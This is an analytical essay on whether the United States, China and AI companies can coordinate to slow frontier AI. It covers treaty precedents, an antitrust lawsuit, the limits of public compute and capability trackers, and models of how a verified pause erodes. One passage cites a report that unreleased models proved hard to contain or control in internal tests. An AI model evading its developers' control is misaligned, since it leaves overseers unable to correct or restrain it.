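The economist Thomas Schelling looked at the smallest group whose members would gain from cooperating even if nobody else joined. In Barrett's problem with ten countries, that group has three members. The political scientist Duncan Snidal used Schelling's idea in 1985 to argue that a few large states can maintain international cooperation together, without one dominant power. Other countries may benefit without contributing, but the few still gain from cooperating.

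An agreement among only some countries has to be able to achieve something without the others. The United States and China would be a good start, since they have 82% of the computing power for AI. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea host the main suppliers of advanced chips, lithography machines and memory. Together, those five governments could deny most new chips to any country that refused to join, which would give other countries a reason to take part. Barnett thinks that the United States and China could each bring their allies into an agreement, and that diplomatic or economic pressure might be enough to bring in a small number of holdouts. This would be harder if more countries were aligned with neither.

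The group's power over new chips does not extend to chips already sold. By Epoch AI's figures, about 18% of AI computing power is outside the United States and China. If the same share applied to the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, other countries would have about 3.6 million.

Another argument is that a crowded race may be less dangerous, because finishing first matters less when ten others will finish within a few months. In the race model, teams would lose less by coming second, so e would be lower. But the runner-up is also closer in a crowded race. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e. If extra teams halve the lead, the leader is as careful as before only if e also halves. Nobody has measured either effect for AI. Developers are still multiplying their spending on compute in 2026, which suggests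 that coming second still matters a great deal to them.

Extra parties can also help as brokers. In 1996 India blocked a treaty banning all nuclear tests at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Scientists from Sweden and other countries had spent two decades preparing the network of seismic stations that monitors for tests. Middle powers could do similar work on AI inspection, where neither the United States nor China would trust equipment the other had designed. But the test ban has not entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several have not.

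### Ozone and autonomous weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. It began with 24 countries and the European Community, and now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. Its members have phased out nearly all of these chemicals, even though the theories about group size imply that the agreement should have been either small or ineffective.

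Few countries could have wrecked the Montreal Protocol at the start. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. The treaty could take effect once it was ratified by 11 countries together accounting for two thirds of world consumption, so no single small country could hold it up. American officials had also calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if it acted alone.

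The founders then gave other countries economic reasons to join. Members stopped buying the chemicals from non-members and later stopped selling to them. In 1990 they created a fund to pay poorer countries' costs, and China and India, which could have become large producers, joined over the next two years. Barrett credits the trade restrictions in particular, because each new member left non-members with fewer countries to trade with.

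An AI agreement could copy this by selling chips only to members. But chemical companies had substitutes for CFCs that they could sell at a profit, and the spray cans that used CFCs had little military value. Outsiders could also detect cheating by sampling the air, which would not reveal a secret AI training run. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was making a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

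The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding each strike, went much worse. Governments decided in 2013 to discuss these weapons. They did not agree to start developing rules until 21 November 2026, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

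The Geneva talks include more than 120 countries, but the number of participants probably explains little of the delay. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further work on the subject. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, and some of the countries with the most advanced weapons did not want binding rules. Russia has resisted them for years, and in 2026 the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. A treaty without those countries would not cover much of what it was meant to control. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel would probably have agreed no faster if they had negotiated alone.

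Both treaties had large memberships, but the ozone negotiators found a way to proceed without any one small country and to put pressure on the rest, while at the weapons talks every objector had a veto. Two cases can't settle whether more actors make agreement harder, especially as these two differ in many other ways.

### Four companies and a lawsuit

A small group can also face legal challenges from outsiders. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued all four firms on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers.

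Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports the subscribers' argument that rivals who agree to develop AI more slowly than they would under competition harm customers by making their subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the subscribers trace the coordination back to July, when senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking the government to support a global effort.

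The subscribers oppose a private agreement among the companies to slow down. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. The lawsuit would stop the companies from slowing down together, though each says that competition makes it hard to do so alone.

The subscribers may well lose. American courts generally require evidence of an agreement, and four executives who publicly endorse an idea have not necessarily made one. But if they did make one, a good motive might not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit may lead company lawyers to forbid executives from discussing the details of an agreement.

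The government could remove this obstacle. Amodei had asked it to mediate the discussions or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

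Even with a waiver, an agreement among the four companies might not be enough. Chinese developers trail by only a few months, so they could take the lead during a longer slowdown unless they joined it.

### Who could defeat an agreement alone

Most of these arguments make more sense if the number that matters is how many actors could defeat an agreement by themselves. A hundred countries without large data centres do little to complicate a cap on training, while one country with enough hidden chips could ruin it. The number depends on what the agreement covers:

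| Agreement | Who could defeat it alone | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about AI incidents | Nobody, though each absence leaves a gap | 0 |
| A verified cap on training | Any government able to hide enough chips for a banned run | The United States, China and perhaps a few others |
| A ban on releasing dangerous weights | Any developer that can train such a model and is willing to publish it | up to about 12 |

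The growing number of developers is less of a problem for a cap on compute than it seems, because a government that wants to comply can inspect the companies in its own country. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it especially hard to cheat, since the companies that own their chips could cut off their access. Under a ban on releasing models, however, each new developer adds to the danger, and the amount of compute it has hardly matters once it has a model to release.

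The number of actors able to defeat a cap will grow as training methods improve. Training a model at today's frontier in 90 days takes about 160,000 H100s. The five largest owners hold 71% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, which leaves 5.8 million for everyone else. At most 36 other owners could therefore have enough for such a run. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, that maximum rises to about 360 owners after one year and 3,600 after two, even if nobody buys another chip. The true numbers are lower because holdings are uneven and many of these owners would be open to inspection. But within two years, the 3,800 chips that trained Mistral's Large 4 would be more than enough to train a model at today's frontier.

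## What public trackers of AI measure and miss

Counting the owners who could train a frontier model requires knowing how many chips exist and who has them. Governments publish little about either, so many public estimates come from Epoch AI, which gets much of its money from the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Epoch AI publishes its methods and corrections, so outsiders can check how reliable its numbers are.

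### The capability index

Epoch AI's capability index puts models on one scale even if they took different tests, much as exam boards compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. A computer estimates all three values from benchmark scores alone. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, are equally difficult. But a model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

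Epoch AI, which owns the index, says it combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The paper *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of each step, as they do for IQ. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's score can shift when new data arrive, even if the model hasn't changed.

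A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included in the index. This rule excludes unreliable results, but also any model that nobody outside the company can test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* argues that the method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. The method could do so only after developers released the faster-improving models or published their scores. A third-party profile, *Epoch AI*, reports that Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, based mostly on internal benchmarks. Anthropic might therefore see an acceleration months before the public does.

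### Chip sales, owners and imports

Few companies publish how many AI chips they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing its revenue from AI hardware by estimated prices. For Google's chips, it starts from the earnings of Broadcom, which supplies them, and for Amazon's, from the size of Amazon's data centres. Its Huawei figures combine other analysts' estimates. It suggests that the US Commerce Department's much lower Huawei figure for 2025 may have covered only chips made entirely in China, in which case the department's error was smaller than it looked.

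Nvidia provided a rare check by disclosing that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. The model of You and colleagues gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. They later fixed a bug that had made their Nvidia counts too low, but this moved the Hopper count further above Nvidia's figure. They then raised their price assumptions, which brought the counts almost back to where they had started. The adjustment was sensible, but Nvidia's disclosure is now partly built into the model and no longer tests it independently. The same update raised the estimated computing power of Google's chips by 36%, mainly because it assumed that Google had switched to newer chips sooner.

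Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes a separate dataset that divides the chips among owners using company disclosures, capital spending and analysts' estimates. Nine days after launching the dataset in April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". The error inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which was about as much as the dataset then credited to all Chinese companies (just over 5%). Two weeks later Epoch AI added smuggled chips, which raised China's share by roughly three percentage points.

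To track where chips are, Epoch AI combines customs records with data on domestic production. Most trade statistics use broad product codes that mix AI hardware with other goods (Federal Reserve, 2026). Customs records can also conflict, as Juniewicz found for servers sent through Malaysia (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

A chip's location doesn't show who uses it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) notes that American computing infrastructure also helps Chinese models spread. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a newer index that, unlike H100-equivalents, includes memory and the connections between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

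### Data centres from above

Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, permits and satellite images. It looks for cooling units like those it counted at Horinger, rows of backup generators and a substation. For a Google building in Omaha, its estimate of cooling capacity almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It has also made larger mistakes. For example, it wrongly estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook one type of cooling for another. The method doesn't work on standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

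Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. The figure was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Part of the growth in the catalogue's total therefore comes from better searching.

Most of the sites in the catalogue are in the United States, and Epoch AI says it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, a site just under that limit could hold nearly 100,000 H100-equivalents, roughly enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in four months. The catalogue therefore covers the largest declared projects well but is much less likely to include the sites that someone cheating on an agreement would choose.

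### Trackers of use

Microsoft's AI diffusion reports estimate the share of working-age people in each country who use AI. They start from data on Microsoft's own products and adjust for people who use other devices, so the estimates depend more on the adjustment in countries where Microsoft has few customers. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts samples of Claude conversations by the kind of work involved. Stanford University's AI Index is an annual report that mostly compiles figures from other sources. Hugging Face counts downloads of each model from its site.

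| Tracker | Unit | Coverage | Typical delay | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, capability | Index points | Models with four usable scores | Weeks | Mainly donors |
| Epoch AI, chip sales and owners | H100-equivalents | Five chip designers | About a quarter | Mainly donors |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | Share of computing power by country | Countries with usable trade data | Months | Mainly donors |
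| Epoch AI, data centres | Megawatts, H100-equivalents | 96 sites | Weeks to months | Mainly donors |
| Microsoft's diffusion reports | Share of working-age people | Most countries, by extrapolation | Months | Microsoft |
| Anthropic's Economic Index | Share of conversations | Claude users | Months | Anthropic |
| Stanford's AI Index | Many | Worldwide | Up to a year or more | Stanford and sponsors, which have included Google and OpenAI |
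| Hugging Face downloads | Downloads in 30 days | One website | Days | Hugging Face |

Microsoft and Anthropic sell AI and choose what to publish about its use. Their reports are still useful because no outsider has the underlying records. Download counts are the most current measure but probably the hardest to interpret, because one company's automated tests may download the same model hundreds of times, while another company may download it once and copy it to a thousand servers.

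### Two estimates that agreed

ChinaTalk estimated China's computing power once from supply and once from demand, and the authors compared their results only after finishing both estimates. The supply estimate, which counts Chinese-made chips as well as imported, smuggled and rented ones, was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The demand estimate was also 2.8 million, although the article presenting it gives the supply estimate as 2.7 million.

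Nick Corvino's demand estimate for ChinaTalk starts with the services that people in China use, such as chatbots, video generation and surveillance. Corvino estimated that these keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, which takes 431,000 if chips in service are busy 55% of the time. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. Corvino then divided this total by 20%, the assumed share of all China's chips that are working at any moment, to get 2.8 million. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. Corvino admits to a good deal of "vibes-based guessing".

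The last step also seems to count idle time twice, because the 431,000 already includes chips waiting for work. If the 20% applied only to running chips (237,000 plus an average of about 34,000 for training), the total would be about 1.4 million. That is half the published figure and below the supply-side range, so we can learn very little from the agreement between the two estimates.

A reader of the supply-side article suggested a better check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese official figures usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China, excluding rentals, is about 1.8 million. The two are reasonably close, though the officials may not have counted smuggled chips.

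### What the trackers can't see

**Unreleased models.** Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to the article, these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

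If companies did that, the public measurements would become misleading. Suppose they released nothing after January and open developers matched January's best public model in May. The index would show that open models had caught up, even though the companies had made four more months of progress in private and the real lag might be growing. Chip sales would offer a clue, since companies would still be buying far more computing power than their public models seemed to need.

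**Stolen weights.** A government that stole a frontier model's weights would have no lag, but the index would still show its country's developers months behind. The government would have no reason to publish test results, and the company might not know about the theft. Chip counts and satellite images wouldn't reveal it either, because a single server can be enough to run a model.

**Military systems.** Corvino found that military use of AI leaves almost no public trace. He groups it with surveillance and industrial systems in a miscellaneous category that he estimates at 45,000 H100-equivalents, the figure he is least confident in. An armed force could adapt a public model for cyberattacks or targeting without changing any published figure.

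Hugging Face can count downloads of an open-weight model, but it can't count the copies people run afterwards, so a criminal group could use a modified copy for months unnoticed.

**Unrecorded chips.** C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, says its count of diverted chips "almost certainly" understates the true volume, because it includes only chips named in six months of available records. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that data from their firm, SemiAnalysis, show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. At a kilowatt each, that would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, close to the top of Epoch AI's range, though the SemiAnalysis figure may include chips smuggled in 2026. SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model to companies instead of publishing it, according to FAS, so paying customers may know more than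 the public does.

### Why a calm picture can mislead

Public data depend on what companies publish or sell, and each resulting gap makes the situation look calmer than it is. Companies also exaggerate their progress, for instance by tuning models to benchmarks or counting everyone who ever opened an account as a user. The trackers therefore probably overstate some commercial progress and miss the changes that matter most to an agreement.

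What researchers stop publishing can be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. AI companies have also become more secretive. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI staff said that data on training compute were much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. A tracker could record what each developer has stopped disclosing with almost no effort.

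| Sign | What outsiders can measure now | How often | What they can't measure at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap copies of frontier capability | Lag between released models | Monthly | Lag behind unreleased models; stolen or private copies |
| Weaker control over chips | Sales by the main designers | Quarterly | Where every chip is |
| Weaker control over chips | China's total, to within a factor of two or three | Yearly | Secret military clusters |
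| Working AI agents | Tasks that released agents can finish | Monthly | Number of agents acting without an owner |
| Economic dependence | Share of workers and businesses using AI | Quarterly | Output lost in 30 days without AI |
| Hardening rivalry | Public talks, laws and export rules | Monthly | Private offers and refusals |
| Growing number of actors | Developers near the public frontier | Monthly | Secret programmes |

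### What governments could add

Companies already know many of the numbers that public trackers miss, so a law could require companies to report them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A new rule could also cover the capabilities of models that companies use only internally. ChinaTalk recommends that cloud companies identify their customers, as the Biden administration proposed in 2024. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* proposes a notification requirement for AI chips.

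Reports are reliable only if the people who file them are honest, so an agreement between rivals would also need inspections. Inspectors could count the hardware at Huawei's Horinger campus, where the current estimate has a very wide range. They would have much more trouble finding stolen model weights, which fit on a few disks.

Intelligence agencies are the most likely to discover thefts and secret military projects, but sharing what they know can expose their sources. They have sometimes shared it anyway. In 1993 the United States showed the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The agency demanded access, and North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors can use shared intelligence to decide where to look, but they still need the government to let them in.

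### Could tracking feed a race?

Lower-ranked countries or companies can cite a public ranking to argue for spending more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, disaster is least likely when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A public map of data centres could also help saboteurs.

But ignorance can also intensify a race. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on closing the "missile gap". By September 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful, but the United States was already expanding its own force and kept doing so.

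AI developers can test each other's released models within days, and large governments can watch data centers with their own satellites. The leading rivals learn little from public tracking that they couldn't find out themselves, but smaller countries and the public can use it to check official claims. Publishing test results for unreleased models is riskier, because a company that learns exactly how far ahead its rival is may cut its safety testing to catch up. Developers could report those results confidentially to a government body, which could publish only whether any model had passed an agreed danger threshold.

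## Points of no return and gradual erosion

An agreed danger threshold would give governments a warning they could act on, but someone has to know where to set it. This is harder for some signs than for others, because the developments they track close the window for coordination in different ways.

Some changes happen suddenly and others build up gradually. Once Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3, for example, nobody could withdraw them. By contrast, smugglers add to the hidden stock of chips one shipment at a time, training gets cheaper every year, and companies grow more dependent on AI. Relations between the United States and China could worsen over years or collapse overnight in a war over Taiwan.

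Slow change can cause a sudden loss. Hidden chips, for example, accumulate gradually, but a cap on training fails as soon as one owner has enough of them for a training run that exceeds it.

A point of no return is the moment after which no effective agreement is possible, even if governments later want one. Negotiations on international control of the bomb had failed more than two years before the Soviet test of August 1949, although the well-known date of the test can look like the point of no return.

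### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Barnett's paper, from August 2026, starts with the strict regime that Scher and colleagues drafted and asks what could make it unworkable. He describes 15 pathways in four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Cheats defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments can't track existing chips; governments can't track new production | |
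| Training thresholds | | Distributed training; failed limits on research | Better training methods; new kinds of AI and longer inference |
| Dangerous models | | | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that runs by itself |
| Politics | Company influence; refusal of inspection; weak enforcement | Dependence and public support for AI; geopolitical change | |

Barnett defines a "catastrophically dangerous" model as one that could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help build another that could, or be modified to do either. This definition is so broad that it includes a model that is harmless in itself but good enough at AI research to substantially help build a dangerous one.

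According to Barnett, eight of the other 14 pathways can lead directly to the training of a catastrophically dangerous model. A developer can't prove that it has deleted every copy of such a model's weights, partly because training spreads them over many chips. One of the eight pathways is a government refusing inspection, which Barnett rates as reversible. The government could allow inspection a year later, but that wouldn't undo a model trained in the meantime. The ratings therefore understate the permanent damage a reversible failure can do.

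His main conclusion is that no reliable indicator comes before a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to measure whether a model could drive AI research by itself, and before a model is trained, nobody knows what it will be able to do. He therefore advises governments to act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and keeping the United States and China talking.

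### What could count against acting early

The passage of time can't prove this advice wrong. If an agreement is still possible at the end of 2027, the threshold may lie further ahead, and if it isn't, governments waited too long. Someone could have made the same argument in 2023, and it would support almost any precaution, however expensive. Whether the advice is good depends on what the early measures cost and whether they work, and evidence can bear on both.

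Thresholds may be easier to see than Barnett thinks. Once an agreement names a cap on training compute, analysts can easily calculate how many hidden chips would defeat it. It is harder to know which capabilities are dangerous, and so where to set the cap. If testers kept finding dangerous capabilities in closed models several months before open models had them, waiting would be less risky than he suggests.

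The strongest objection to the advice is that the measures could also backfire. A stricter effort to keep chip production concentrated might cause more of it to be hidden, as export controls did with Huawei's orders.

The essay *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* warns that international restraint could concentrate power, give ground to authoritarian governments, and cause a backlash without making anyone safer. Progress could also build up during a pause and then hit a society that hadn't adapted to it. The essay still concludes that we should try hard to be able to restrain AI. Most of its objections apply to a halt, which is a much bigger step than counting chips.

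*Radical Optionality*, which argues for building up governments' capacity to regulate AI, gives another reason to start early: institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty may have no time left to prepare. For example, the scientists who prepared the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban needed two decades.

Acting too early is also easier to correct if the agreement has an exit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the remaining members would have time to respond if an outsider suddenly obtained enough chips to compete. The best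 argument for Barnett's advice is that governments can end a treaty but can't recall released weights.

The uncertainty that makes early action sensible may also make it harder to agree on. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) found that players in laboratory games about climate change almost always cooperated to avoid a dangerous threshold if they knew where it was. Uncertainty about the severity of the damage made little difference. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) found that cooperation held up when uncertainty about the threshold's location was small but collapsed when it was large.

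Suppose, for example, that a country loses 1 from each unit of restraint and would lose 50 in a disaster. If the threshold could be anywhere within a range of 100 units, one more unit of restraint lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 0.5 to the country, less than the 1 it loses, so it doesn't add the unit. If the range is only 10 units, the same unit lowers the risk by 10 points and is worth 5, so the country adds it.

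Governments could get around part of this problem by choosing an artificial line, such as a training cap, and treating it as the real one. But crossing it would not automatically cause a disaster, so they would have to deter violations themselves.

### An agreement with a clock

The economist Li Gan (2026) calculates how long such a deterrent could last in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The paper was partly a response to Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause frontier AI from 2035 to 2040.

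In Gan's model, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. The follower can cheat by restarting its research in secret. The response window, *w*, is the time the leader then has to find out and respond before the follower catches up.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's work. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. That is why a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If its own research ran at a constant speed *a*, with a gap *G* and a diffusion rate δ, the catch-up time would be

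T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

More compute raises *a* and so shortens T. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months to catch up, even though the capability gap hasn't changed.

A country's temptation to cheat depends on how much it values each outcome. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and control over AI a value of 4, which the two countries share equally unless one pulls ahead. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

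| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats successfully | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

If inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that it stays hidden throughout the window is e^(−mw). A cheat who is caught ends up in a race worth 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

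2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw)

Solving this for *m* gives *m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383 measures how tempting it is to cheat. When the window gets shorter, inspectors have to find cheating faster.

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. The pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement can therefore hold only if

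ξ/w ≤ 0.0556

The shortest window that allows this is 0.383 divided by 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months in month 18.9, with no unusual change in the chips or the models. The agreement has been losing value steadily and is now worth less than the 1.0 that a race offers, so both countries would rather race than pay for another round. Smooth growth in compute has therefore produced an abrupt end. An outsider tracking only the capability gap would have had no warning, because the gap stayed the same throughout.

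Real governments don't know such values to two decimal places, so they would probably argue for months about whether to continue. Gan also solves each review date separately, so the model doesn't show whether countries that expected the agreement to fail in month 19 would start cheating earlier.

How long the agreement can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and the agreement could last through month 31.8. After that, a planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, but they have only 12 at the start, so they couldn't reach an agreement at all.

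Rivals have less time to respond when they are more evenly matched. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and relies entirely on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the original cost, but an agreement becomes possible again if the cost is halved. China's growing chip production could therefore shorten the response window even if Chinese models stayed as far behind as they are now.

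### Which of Gan's inputs are assumed

Nearly all the inputs are assumptions. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The risks of catastrophe, the development costs and the monitoring cost are also illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan also assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated, and that a country can restart its own research as soon as it discovers the cheating. The agreement would last only until month 10.9 if restarting took two months, or if compute doubled every three months.

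The model implies that the window shrinks, but the date depends on those guesses. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast for Plan A, though it raises serious doubt about a five-year pause.

Even the shrinking depends on what counts as a decisive breakout. Gan assumes that the leader loses its position once the follower overtakes its frozen models. But in Gan's simulation, if the follower starts cheating at once and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. That kind of cheating isn't decisive if all that matters is who reaches that level first.

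The model also lets a cheat use compute that keeps growing throughout the pause. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, new chips would go only to monitored sites, where a secret programme would struggle to use them. That should slow the clock, and a freeze on installing chips would stop it. If researchers kept finding better training methods, the clock would speed up.

Deterrence in this model gives governments little security. At the minimum level of monitoring, 68% of attempts to cheat would still succeed, and countries comply only because cheating isn't quite worth the risk. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, they would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would accept. A government that believed it had a 68% chance of missing a breakout would probably refuse to sign.

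Two of Gan's variations change how long an agreement could last. In the first, inspectors also verify that both countries do the same amount of safety research, which makes cooperation safer, and it could last until month 25.5. The second replaces the milder risk estimates with the AI Futures Project's, which give a race an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first no agreement is possible, because a race is so dangerous that neither country would believe the other's threat to restart it. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, so the window for an agreement opens late, and it closes early, at month 10.4.

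### Loss without a date

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of human influence that might have no decisive date. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people to work, pay taxes and staff the police. If AI did most of that work, the pressure to serve people would weaken, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. The paper compares the result to oil states, which depend less on their taxpayers and tend to listen to them less.

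Attempts to fix one part of this problem can make another worse. A government could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Countries that gave up some of AI's economic benefits to avoid this might also fall behind countries that didn't.

Under gradual disempowerment, the coordination window would technically stay open, because the American and Chinese leaders could still sign an agreement. But voters who wanted an agreement might have lost the means to make their leaders listen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes formal authority, which people can keep, from real influence. It calls disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence.

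Kulveit and colleagues consider the loss effectively irreversible, but list its tipping points as an open research question. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Labour's share of US GDP has stayed around 60% for more than a century, so a lasting fall would be easy to see.

There is already some evidence about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs in chatbot conversations that users were adopting distorted beliefs or acting against their own values. These signs became more common during 2025, and by November about 4% of the conversations involved a user who seemed moderately vulnerable. But users had chosen to rate these conversations, so a change in who gives ratings could explain part of the rise. A person trusting a chatbot too much is also very different from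 a government ignoring its citizens.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but hardly any that would slow it down. In the past, people threatened by new machines have gone on strike, rioted and formed political movements. American screenwriters won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023. Jedlička therefore expects the path to branch, reverse or jump, and thinks that the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social break before the technology arrives.

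Jedlička is probably right that people won't be passive, but resistance can fail. The Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, didn't stop the factories. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to make protest easier for governments to predict and suppress.

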